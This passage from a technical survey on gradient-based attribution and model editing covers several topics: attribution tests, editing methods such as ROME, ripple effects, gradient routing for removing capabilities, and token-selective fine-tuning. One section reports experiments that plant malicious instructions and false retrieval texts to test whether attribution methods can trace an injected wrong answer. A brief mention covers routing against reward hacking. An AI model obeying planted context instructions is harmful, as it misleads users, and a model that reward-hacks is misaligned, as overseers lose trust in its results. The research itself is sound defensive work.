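Suppose the prompt contains tokens A and B, and the model generates C and then D. C gets 0.9 of its score from A and 0.1 from B. D gets 0.1 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.7 from C.

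| Score for D | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Including influence through C | 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 | 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 |

Leaving out C reverses the ranking. For longer answers, let W be the matrix of direct scores, with a row of zeros for each prompt token. The total influence is then W + W² + W³ + …, which equals W(I − W)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

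CAGE makes strong assumptions by setting negative scores to zero and making each row add up to one. The first rule removes tokens that made a prediction less likely. Under the second, a word that grammar almost fully determines passes on as much influence as a number the model had to calculate. Walker and Ewetz say signed scores would cancel and become unstable along the routes, and find the method works worse without either rule.

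The test of CAGE used word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. The table shows the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. A sentence's perturbation score is the drop in the answer's log-probability when end-of-text tokens replace that sentence.

| Model | Integrated gradients, direct | With CAGE | Perturbation, direct | With CAGE |
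|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

CAGE improves the perturbation score in all four models but clearly helps integrated gradients only in the smallest. This measure rewards an even spread over the relevant sentences, so it would penalise a correct score if one sentence mattered much more than the others.

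### Networks with a known answer

A token score is hard to judge when nobody knows how the model reached its answer. Hao (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting every weight of some small LSTMs by hand. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

One task was to decide whether a string contains any of four ordered pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two networks that solve it perfectly. One counts letters and pairs, while the other moves among a fixed set of states. In the deletion test, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until no pair was left. The table shows how much of the string Hao had to remove, so lower is better.

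| Score | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 43% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Replacing one letter with zeros | 62% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 96% |
| Plain gradient | 98% | 96% |
| Random | 96% | 96% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and was barely better than random on the other, although the two networks give the same answer for every string. In the state-based network, the plain gradient and gradient times input gave a nonzero score only to the last letter. In a third network, which matches brackets, saturation made all three gradient scores zero everywhere.

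Hao's plain gradient score sums the signed entries of each gradient vector, so positive and negative entries can cancel, which can't happen with a norm. In a task that compares the number of a's and b's, this made every score exactly zero. The results for the plain gradient therefore don't fully apply to the gradient norm. Hao also built the networks with almost completely saturated gates, which probably makes the failures more extreme than they would be in a trained model.

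The string "aacb" contains the same kind of redundancy as attention self-repair, because either "a" can form a pair with the "b". In the counting network, both gradient times input and replacing one letter with zeros gave the two a's a score of zero. Both methods also give zero when the output is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both inputs are 1. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 there, because its path starts where the output still rises.

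### The dispute over deletion tests

In Hao's task, a string with a letter removed is still a valid input, but a sentence with words missing is unlike most of a model's training text. Deleting words may therefore change the model's output more because the sentence is damaged than because those words were important. If so, a gradient score could correctly measure the importance of words in the original sentence and still fail the deletion test.

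The choice of test can also favour one type of score. On the word problems with Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients found the relevant sentences better than the perturbation score did (0.58 against 0.23). When Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of their scores, the perturbation score did slightly better. It has an advantage in this test because it is computed using the same replacement, so it directly measures the effect of the test's first step.

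One response is the soft deletion test, which removes words less abruptly. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. Huang and Chan found that these tests reward methods for giving high scores overall, because higher scores keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and gradient times input kept 19. Random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.086.

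To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. Scores of 0.25 and 0.81, for example, become 0.5 and 0.9 with a power of one half, which raises their average from 0.53 to 0.70. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

The "keep" test measures how well the high-scoring words preserve the original prediction, and the "remove" test measures how much the prediction changes without them. Higher scores are better on both tests. The results are averages over five datasets.

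| Score | Keep, Llama-3.1-8B | Keep, Mistral-7B | Remove, Llama-3.1-8B | Remove, Mistral-7B | Seconds per review, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 | |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 6.45 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.32 |
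| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 | 17.50 |

The last two are perturbation methods. Value Zeroing sets one token's representation to zero at a time, and ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives from another language model, which keeps the text more natural. (Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save time, so it may be better than it looks here.)

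In the "keep" test, the gradient scores clearly beat random scores and match Value Zeroing, and the plain gradient takes about a seventieth of Value Zeroing's time. In the "remove" test, the gradient scores are no better than random on Mistral or Llama-3.1-70B. On Llama-3.1-70B, the results are 0.385 for the plain gradient, 0.378 for Value Zeroing and 0.377 for random scores.

Grad-ELLM has the highest average in the "remove" test on both of the smaller models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, it averages 0.55, compared with 0.57 for Value Zeroing and 0.50 for random. Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same tests, which gives it an unfair advantage.

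A second version of the tests used the attention weights from the original text, so removing words could not change where the model attends. The plain gradient and gradient times input then beat a random baseline in both tests on both models. This supports the defence of gradient scores, since part of their failure seems to come from how attention shifts in a damaged text. But those shifts are a real effect of removing a word, and a gradient can't predict them well when the change is large.

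Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with some embeddings set to zero still differs from anything a model normally reads. Integrated gradients has the same weakness, because the scaled-down embeddings along its path don't correspond to any token.

### Finding planted passages

Tests with planted evidence avoid the problem because they compare the scores with passages already known to have caused the answer. Wang and colleagues wrote a malicious instruction telling the model to give a particular wrong answer, and inserted it at five random places in a long document. They split the document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five most responsible for that answer. In a second experiment, they planted five false texts in the collection from which a question-answering system retrieves 50 texts per question.

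The table shows precision, the share of the five picks that were malicious, for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of each kind. A passage's gradient score is the sum of its tokens' gradient norms.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Planted false texts (NQ) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
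| Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

The gradient norm was close to chance in both experiments. A MuSiQue document has about 112 passages, about six of which contain part of an instruction, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.05. With five false texts among 50, random picks would get 0.10. The gradient norm was clearly better than chance only on HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, where it scored 0.33.

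Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long texts. Redundancy could also explain the poor result. Each copy of the instruction can produce the wrong answer alone, as each "a" can complete a pair in Hao's strings, so a small change to one copy may have little effect. Removing one passage at a time has the same weakness and also did poorly. Position may also matter, because the gradient at the embeddings tends to be largest at the start and end of a text, whatever the words are. Planting a single copy in the middle of each document would help separate these explanations. The experiment didn't include gradient times input or integrated gradients, which could do better.

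The other methods all change the context and measure the probability of the answer. A passage's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to different sets of other passages. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. To save compute, TracLLM scores large groups of passages, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until only single passages are left. When Wang and colleagues planted three copies of the attack text and removed the five passages that TracLLM found, the attack's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 77% to 3%.

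On MuSiQue, scoring each passage by giving it to the model alone took half as long as gradient scoring and was far more accurate. But that method fails when an answer depends on combining two passages. Wang and colleagues planted one passage with a made-up person's favourite phrase and another with an instruction to output that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, scoring each passage alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

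Computing exact Shapley values takes a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of passages. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing them for a simple stand-in for the language model, which predicts each answer token by looking for similar wording in the context. The resulting scores for single tokens are exact, but they describe the stand-in rather than the language model.

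### Second-order scores

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to find tokens that a gradient misses because of saturation. Their score for token i is

M(i) × (0.5 S(i) + 0.5 I(i)).

M(i) estimates how much information attention carries from the token to the prediction, taking into account the size of the token's value vectors. S(i) is the size of the second derivatives of the answer's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. I(i) is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token, so HETA is partly a perturbation method.

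Second derivatives alone can be a poor measure of importance. In the example with the output 8x₁ + x₂², the second derivative is 0 for token 1 and 2 for token 2. S would therefore be 0 for token 1, although that token accounts for half of the output.

A curvature term can also miss most of a large change, as in the saturated attention example. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat when z is very negative. At z = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.000045. If z rises to 2, the function rises by 2.13. The slope alone gives an estimate of 0.0005 for that rise, and adding the second-order term increases the estimate only to 0.004.

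HETA's reported results are much better than this suggests. In a removal test with GPT-J-6B, it scored 10.3, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 1.68 for ReAGent. But Pramanik and colleagues used the soft deletion tests without Huang and Chan's correction, so part of HETA's lead could come from how many words each method keeps or removes.

Their second test combines an irrelevant story with a passage that answers a science question. It takes the share of the score that falls on the relevant words and subtracts the share that falls on the story. The result can't exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must come from a different formula.

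A more credible result is the overlap between the highest-scoring tokens and the evidence marked by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Curvature and masking together gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for masking alone and 0.68 for curvature alone. Curvature therefore seems to add some useful information, but masking accounts for most of the combined score.

The reported runtime is also hard to explain. Pramanik and colleagues give 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one A100 chip, with a model of about six billion parameters. Masking every token in turn takes 512 forward passes per text. Even if each pass recomputed only the positions from the masked token onwards, the 1,000 texts would take about 5,000 seconds at the chip's peak speed, not counting the second derivatives. The measured version must therefore have masked far fewer tokens or used a shortcut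 that the formula doesn't include.

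## Choosing where to edit a model

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question and keeps its old answers to all others. Many methods assume that the best place to edit is the layer and position with the most credit for the existing answer. Credit can be measured by the size of the gradient or the size of the effect in activation patching.

A larger gradient at a layer is only a partial reason to edit there. If a weight matrix moves a short distance d against its gradient, the loss falls by about d times the gradient's size. If the gradient has size 4 at one layer and 2 at another, lowering the loss by 1 takes a change of about 0.25 at the first layer or 0.5 at the second. The layer with the larger gradient needs a smaller change, but an edit at the other layer may work just as well and may do less damage to other answers.

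### Rank-one edits

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method, puts the assumption into practice by changing the second MLP matrix of a single layer, using the input at the last token of the subject. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", that token is the "le" of "Needle". Hase, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that ROME edits layer 6 of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J by default because patching experiments had found the largest average effects in early layers.

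Let k be the input at that token and W the matrix. ROME first searches for an output v that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k produces v:

new W = W + uᵀ(v − kW) / (k · u), with u = kC⁻¹.

Multiplying the right-hand side by k gives v. C describes how the inputs to this matrix vary over a large collection of text, and it limits the damage to other facts. For any other input x, the output moves by (x · u)/(k · u) times the intended change. Suppose k = (2, 1) and another input is (0, 1). Without C, u is k, and the other input gets 20% of the change. If inputs vary four times as much along the second coordinate as along the first, u becomes (2, 0.25) and the share falls to about 6%.

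An ordinary gradient step on the same prompt would change every layer, and every position that gets gradient would contribute to each matrix's update. ROME keeps the outer-product form of a single position's contribution but solves for the size of the change instead of using a learning rate.

### Editing without a backward pass

Katz and colleagues simplified the edit further. Their "forward pass shift" also changes the second MLP matrix of one layer, but uses the input x(T) at the last token of the whole prompt. The exact gradient contribution there would be x(T)ᵀδ(T). Since subtracting δ(T) mostly adds the embedding of the new answer, they add this embedding, e, directly:

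new W = W + η x(T)ᵀe.

The method takes one forward pass and no backward pass. The test used 1,000 CounterFact prompts on GPT2-xl, with layer 35 and η = 0.24.

| Method | New answer given | Given for paraphrases | Correct on similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% |
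| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its change over several layers. The last column should stay at 11.2%, because the edit isn't about those subjects.

The shift matches ROME on the edited prompt but does worse on paraphrases, and it makes the model lose almost half of its correct answers about similar subjects. Fine-tuning the same layer has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, so the shift seems to approximate fine-tuning well at that layer.

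The choice of position may explain much of the damage. Prompts about similar subjects tend to share the same relation and final words, so their inputs at the last token are probably similar to x(T). The input at the last subject token depends more on who or what the prompt is about. But ROME and the shift also use different layers and outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

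In GPT2-xl, the last token's backward vector is largest between the second quarter and the middle of the 48 layers, but Katz and colleagues found that the shift worked best in layers 30 to 40. This is only weak evidence against choosing the layer with the largest gradient, because the embedding of the new answer is probably a better substitute for δ near the output.

### Does localisation predict editing success?

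Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. Then they restored the original MLP outputs at one token over five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. For each layer, they took the largest effect at any token.

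They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the assumption held, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

| Information used to predict editing success | Variance explained |
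|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's edits nearly always succeeded, leaving little variation to explain within most layers. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used a second dataset, GPT2-XL, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

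The failure at the last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. The last MLP's output at the subject's last token can't affect a later prediction, so its gradient is exactly zero. A zero gradient can rule out an edit that has to act through a single position, even if the size of a nonzero gradient is a poor guide to the best layer.

Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that were closer to causal tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and added MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The tracing effect never explained more than 3.2 percentage points of additional variance. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely copies the tracing experiment. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

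Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Causal tracing shows which activations carry the answer in the existing model, but it doesn't show where a new answer could enter.

Localisation still has some use. Causal tracing drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. This average result supports the assumption for positions, but Hase and colleagues note that they didn't test whether tracing predicts the best token for each individual fact.

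### Random locations can work as well

A successful edit at a chosen location does not prove that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025) show why in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each of their outputs.

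The same kind of edit was much less effective at 16 random heads than at the 16 chosen ones, and often had no noticeable effect. This initial comparison didn't establish that the chosen heads were special, because the same activation statistics determined both the choice of heads and the edit. Heads that separated true from false poorly therefore also got poor edits.

Wang and Veitch then trained the edits directly to make true answers more likely than false ones. Editing random heads this way often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and the chosen heads gave about the same results as training the output matrices of all heads. Next they tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

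The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be slightly special in some other way. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one model. Optimised edits are also flexible enough to succeed in many places, which is a problem for the assumption because success at the location with the most credit is informative only if edits elsewhere do worse.

### Fine-tuning as an editing method

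Researchers long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for model editing. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) traces its poor results to the order of training. Earlier studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. With 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuning method's success rate rose from 75% to 99.7% when training made repeated passes through the whole set instead. Averaging the gradient over several facts per step also reduced damage to the model's general abilities.

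They then tested the choice of location directly by fine-tuning each of 160 locations in Llama-3-8B separately. For each layer, these were the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, and two individual MLP matrices. They ran similar tests on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning nearly every location gave almost perfect success on the edited questions.

Edits worked best on reworded questions when made in early layers, around layers 3 to 8, with a second, smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General abilities survived best when the edit changed a single MLP matrix, especially in a later layer. The early peak is close to the range that causal tracing had suggested for GPT-J, so average tracing effects may give some indication of where edits generalise. But this comparison is between different models, and Yang and colleagues finally chose layer 22 for Llama-3-8B.

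The resulting method, LocFT-BF, did much better than earlier methods on 3,000 edits to that model. AlphaEdit, one of the methods in the table, restricts each update to directions that should leave a set of other facts unchanged.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | | | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
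| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

LocFT-BF doesn't always lead on reworded questions. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 11.8 and MEMIT scored 40.9, although Yang and colleagues report that adding more varied training prompts closes such gaps. LocFT-BF also benefits from going over all the facts many times, and if edits arrive one by one, it has to retrain on the accumulated set. It scales well. After 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, while its score for general abilities fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

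These scores don't include questions about similar subjects, on which fine-tuning did badly in the test by Katz and colleagues. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) measures such side effects for edits based on longer passages of text. In batches of 1 to 100 edits, its fine-tuning method kept a good balance between learning the new facts and preserving others.

### Predicting unintended changes

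An edit should also change some other answers, and researchers call these changes ripple effects. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model's answer about the currency of his country of citizenship should change too. Other facts about him should stay the same.

The gradient gives a natural way to predict them. Let G(A) be the gradient for fact A over all the weights, and G(B) the gradient for fact B. A small step of size η against G(A) changes B's loss by about

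−η G(A) · G(B).

If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), a step of 0.01 lowers A's loss by 0.25 and B's by 0.24. If B's gradient is (−4, 3) instead, the two are at right angles and B's loss hardly changes. For one weight matrix, the dot product is

Σ Σ (x(i) · x′(j)) (δ(i) · δ′(j)),

with i running over the positions of one prompt and j over those of the other. An edit therefore spreads to another fact when both the inputs and the backward vectors are similar.

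Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, use the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which they call GradSim. After edits with ROME and MEMIT, the correlation between GradSim and how well the new knowledge spread to facts that should change was as high as 0.85. The results form two clusters, successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of this correlation may come from the difference between the clusters.

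High gradient similarity can also spread an edit to statements it shouldn't change. After the DiCaprio edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentences with and without "not" had very similar gradients. When asked which language he speaks, models often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and again the wrong answer had the more similar gradient. GradSim measures whether two predictions share weights, and predictions for logically unrelated or even contradictory statements can share them.

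On the two tasks where facts should stay unchanged, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Facts whose parameters moved together in pretraining were more likely to update together, but their shared movement was only weakly related to damage. The best predictor of damage was how densely other facts that should be preserved surrounded the edited one.

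*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSim on unintended changes across a wider range of topics, with five editing methods and three models. For 1,000 pairs of facts per model, the paper measured how much editing one fact changed the model's output for the other. The paper's own score, CLaRE, uses no gradient and is the cosine similarity between the two facts' activations at the last subject token, taken from one middle layer before the edit.

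| Score | Rank correlation with the size of the change |
|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| CLaRE | 0.70 to 0.92 |

The formula for ROME suggests why CLaRE does better than GradSim. After ROME edits a matrix, the matrix's output for another input x changes in proportion to (x · u)/(k · u), which depends only on the inputs. Backward vectors affect how this change alters a particular answer, but Baser and colleagues measured the size of the change regardless of its direction. GradSim also covers far more weights than these methods edit. The comparison shows that activation similarity is better at finding facts that an edit will disturb, but the gradient may still be useful for predicting whether a specific answer becomes more likely. The correlations would probably be lower for randomly chosen pairs, because Baser and colleagues selected theirs to cover a wide range of effects.

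### Deciding during training where gradient may go

If an edit can override a fact from many places, the old fact may still be in the weights. This matters most for removing dangerous knowledge, because removal has to reach every place that holds it. Edits can also be temporary. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits caused limited changes to activations, mostly from the edited layer onwards, and that later fine-tuning could overwrite these changes.

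Gradient routing avoids the search by choosing the place in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training data. For an activation h and a mask m with one number per entry, the model computes

m h + (1 − m) stop(h),

where stop() is a stop-gradient. This leaves the prediction unchanged but multiplies each entry of the backward vector by its entry in m. With a backward vector of (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and a mask of (1, 0, 0), only (0.6, 0, 0) continues to the layers below. This token can then train the weights that write to the first entry, but not those that write to the other two.

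Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except the first. After training, the output vector for "California" was most closely aligned with that entry, followed by those for related tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", for which they hadn't blocked the gradient. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

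The mask applied only at positions that predict "California". Attention can carry part of the gradient from those positions to earlier ones, where no mask restricts which weights it updates. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore neighbouring tokens, and say that some problems may need masks for whole sequences.

#### Removing a capability

One way to remove a capability is to add extra neurons to some layers, route the gradients from the unwanted data to these neurons during training, and delete them afterwards. A short round of ordinary training then repairs the damage to the rest of the model.

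One experiment used routing to try to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than training without the labelled stories did. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so as the amount of routed data grew. When all the forest and tree stories were labelled, leaving them out of training was the most robust method.

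In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with the model before deletion. The last column shows the increase after a short repair on general text and an attempt to restore the knowledge with two biology passages.

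| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the neurons without the repair hurt performance on general text more than on biology, so the neurons clearly held more than virology. The selective effect appeared only after the repair. It also extended beyond the 20 tokens, as in the California experiment.

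Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Training on the routed tokens builds useful features in the chosen neurons. The model can then use these features on related text that nobody labelled, which lowers the loss on that text and makes the model less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. This would explain why routing can do better than filtering when labels are incomplete, because a filter has no effect on the examples it misses.

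### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes what the mask acts on. Blocking the gradient at an MLP neuron's activation stops unwanted text from updating the neuron's incoming weights, but the text still updates its outgoing weights. The gradient of the outgoing weights is the activation times the backward vector at the MLP's output, which has not passed through the mask. Masking at the activation also alters the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

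Selective gradient masking (SGTM) computes the ordinary gradient for text labelled as unwanted, then sets it to zero for all weights except a reserved group. For some of the text labelled as wanted, it switches the reserved weights off in the forward pass, so that the model learns to work without them. All other text, including unwanted text that the labels missed, trains the whole model as usual. After training, SGTM deletes the reserved weights.

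#### Mislabelled data

Shilov and colleagues tested this with known labelling errors by training models on stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

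Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. However, SGTM reduced English performance somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was roughly the same as the loss filtering reached after 80% of its training.

A second test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. The classifier labelled whole articles, so some biology remained in articles on other subjects. At any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general loss.

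#### Retraining

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mix of biology and other text until their biology loss matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, which alters a finished model's activations | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

The RMU model recovered so quickly that most of the knowledge must have remained in its weights. SGTM was about as robust as never training on the labelled text. Its small lead over the weaker filter may not be meaningful, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak at the start, the two relearned at about the same rate.

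These models are small, and higher loss on biology doesn't prove that a dangerous capability is gone. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used routing against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in unintended ways. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion in fine-tuning.

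#### Gradient size when the location is known

In a routed model, training determines where knowledge is stored, which also allows a direct check of whether gradient size reveals that location. Shilov and colleagues ran this check on a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, so Spanish text had never updated the unreserved attention and MLP weights. They turned off all masks and measured the gradient from new text relative to the size of the weights.

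In the reserved weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English, as the assumption predicts. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, with English only slightly ahead. A large gradient from Spanish text therefore didn't mean that the other weights had learned Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size. Ward and colleagues found even less separation in exploratory experiments with small tasks, where gradient size did not clearly distinguish the weights reserved for unwanted behaviour from the rest.

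## Is the gradient sparse?

Several methods for saving memory or network traffic during training assume that the gradient is sparse. "Sparse" can mean that few positions carry gradient, that few parameters receive it, that it lies in few directions, or that few parameters end up changed. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

A 3×3 weight matrix shows the difference. Suppose only one position contributes to its gradient, with an input of (1, 2, −1) and a backward vector of (2, 1, 3). The gradient is then

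(2, 1, 3); (4, 2, 6); (−2, −1, −3).

This gradient comes from one position and has rank one, but none of its entries is zero, so it affects all nine weights. Suppose training subtracts 0.001 times the gradient and the computer stores weights to two decimal places. The changes range from 0.001 to 0.006, and only the largest survives rounding, so only one of the nine weights changes. The 3×3 identity matrix, by contrast, has full rank even though two thirds of its entries are zero.

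### Training through random positions

Katz and colleagues found near-zero backward vectors at most tokens of short prompts, which gives some support to the claim that the gradient of a single prediction is sparse across positions. When the loss is summed over positions, every position also has its own loss. Methods that skip positions therefore need evidence that training works without the gradient they drop.

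Skipping positions in the backward pass saves memory, because training otherwise has to keep each position's activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (Simoulin, Park et al., 2025) proposes a method called TokenTune. It runs the forward pass on the whole text but picks k positions at random, takes the loss only from those, and applies a stop-gradient to everything the model computes at the others. The chosen positions can still attend to the rest of the text, but no gradient flows back to it.

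With 16 positions, BERT-large averaged 82.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.8 for full fine-tuning. This is less sparse than it sounds, because 16 positions often cover most of a text. The texts average 32 tokens overall and fewer than 14 in two of the seven tasks.

The test on Llama2-7B used longer texts. Training through 10% to 50% of the positions took 64 to 74 GiB of memory and gave average scores between 60.7 and 61.5 on question-answering benchmarks, with no clear trend. The model scored 60.7 before any fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning didn't fit on the hardware, so the closest comparison is with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. LoRA reached 62.2 with all positions and 62.1 with 30% of them. Even the best of these scores is only about 1.5 points above the original model's, so the test shows little about how much the missing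 gradient matters.

Random selection also weakens some routes more than others. If each position has a 20% chance of selection, its own loss trains it in one step out of 5. Gradient from a later position's loss reaches it in a single hop only when both positions are selected, which happens in one step out of 25. A two-hop route needs three selected positions, which happens in one step out of 125. Compared with the gradient from a position's own loss, single-hop routes therefore get a fifth of their normal weight and two-hop routes get a twenty-fifth. TokenTune doesn't correct for this, so it moves training partway towards myopic training.

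### Training through the last positions

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, argue that the choice of positions should depend on the architecture. Under their Token Hypothesis, almost any small set of positions works in a bidirectional model, while a causal model should be trained through the last M positions, which have the most context. The table shows accuracy with full fine-tuning, on Llama 3-8B for the first two tasks and Qwen3-VL-8B for the others.

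| Task | All positions | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 300 | M = 500 | Memory, all positions | Memory, M = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
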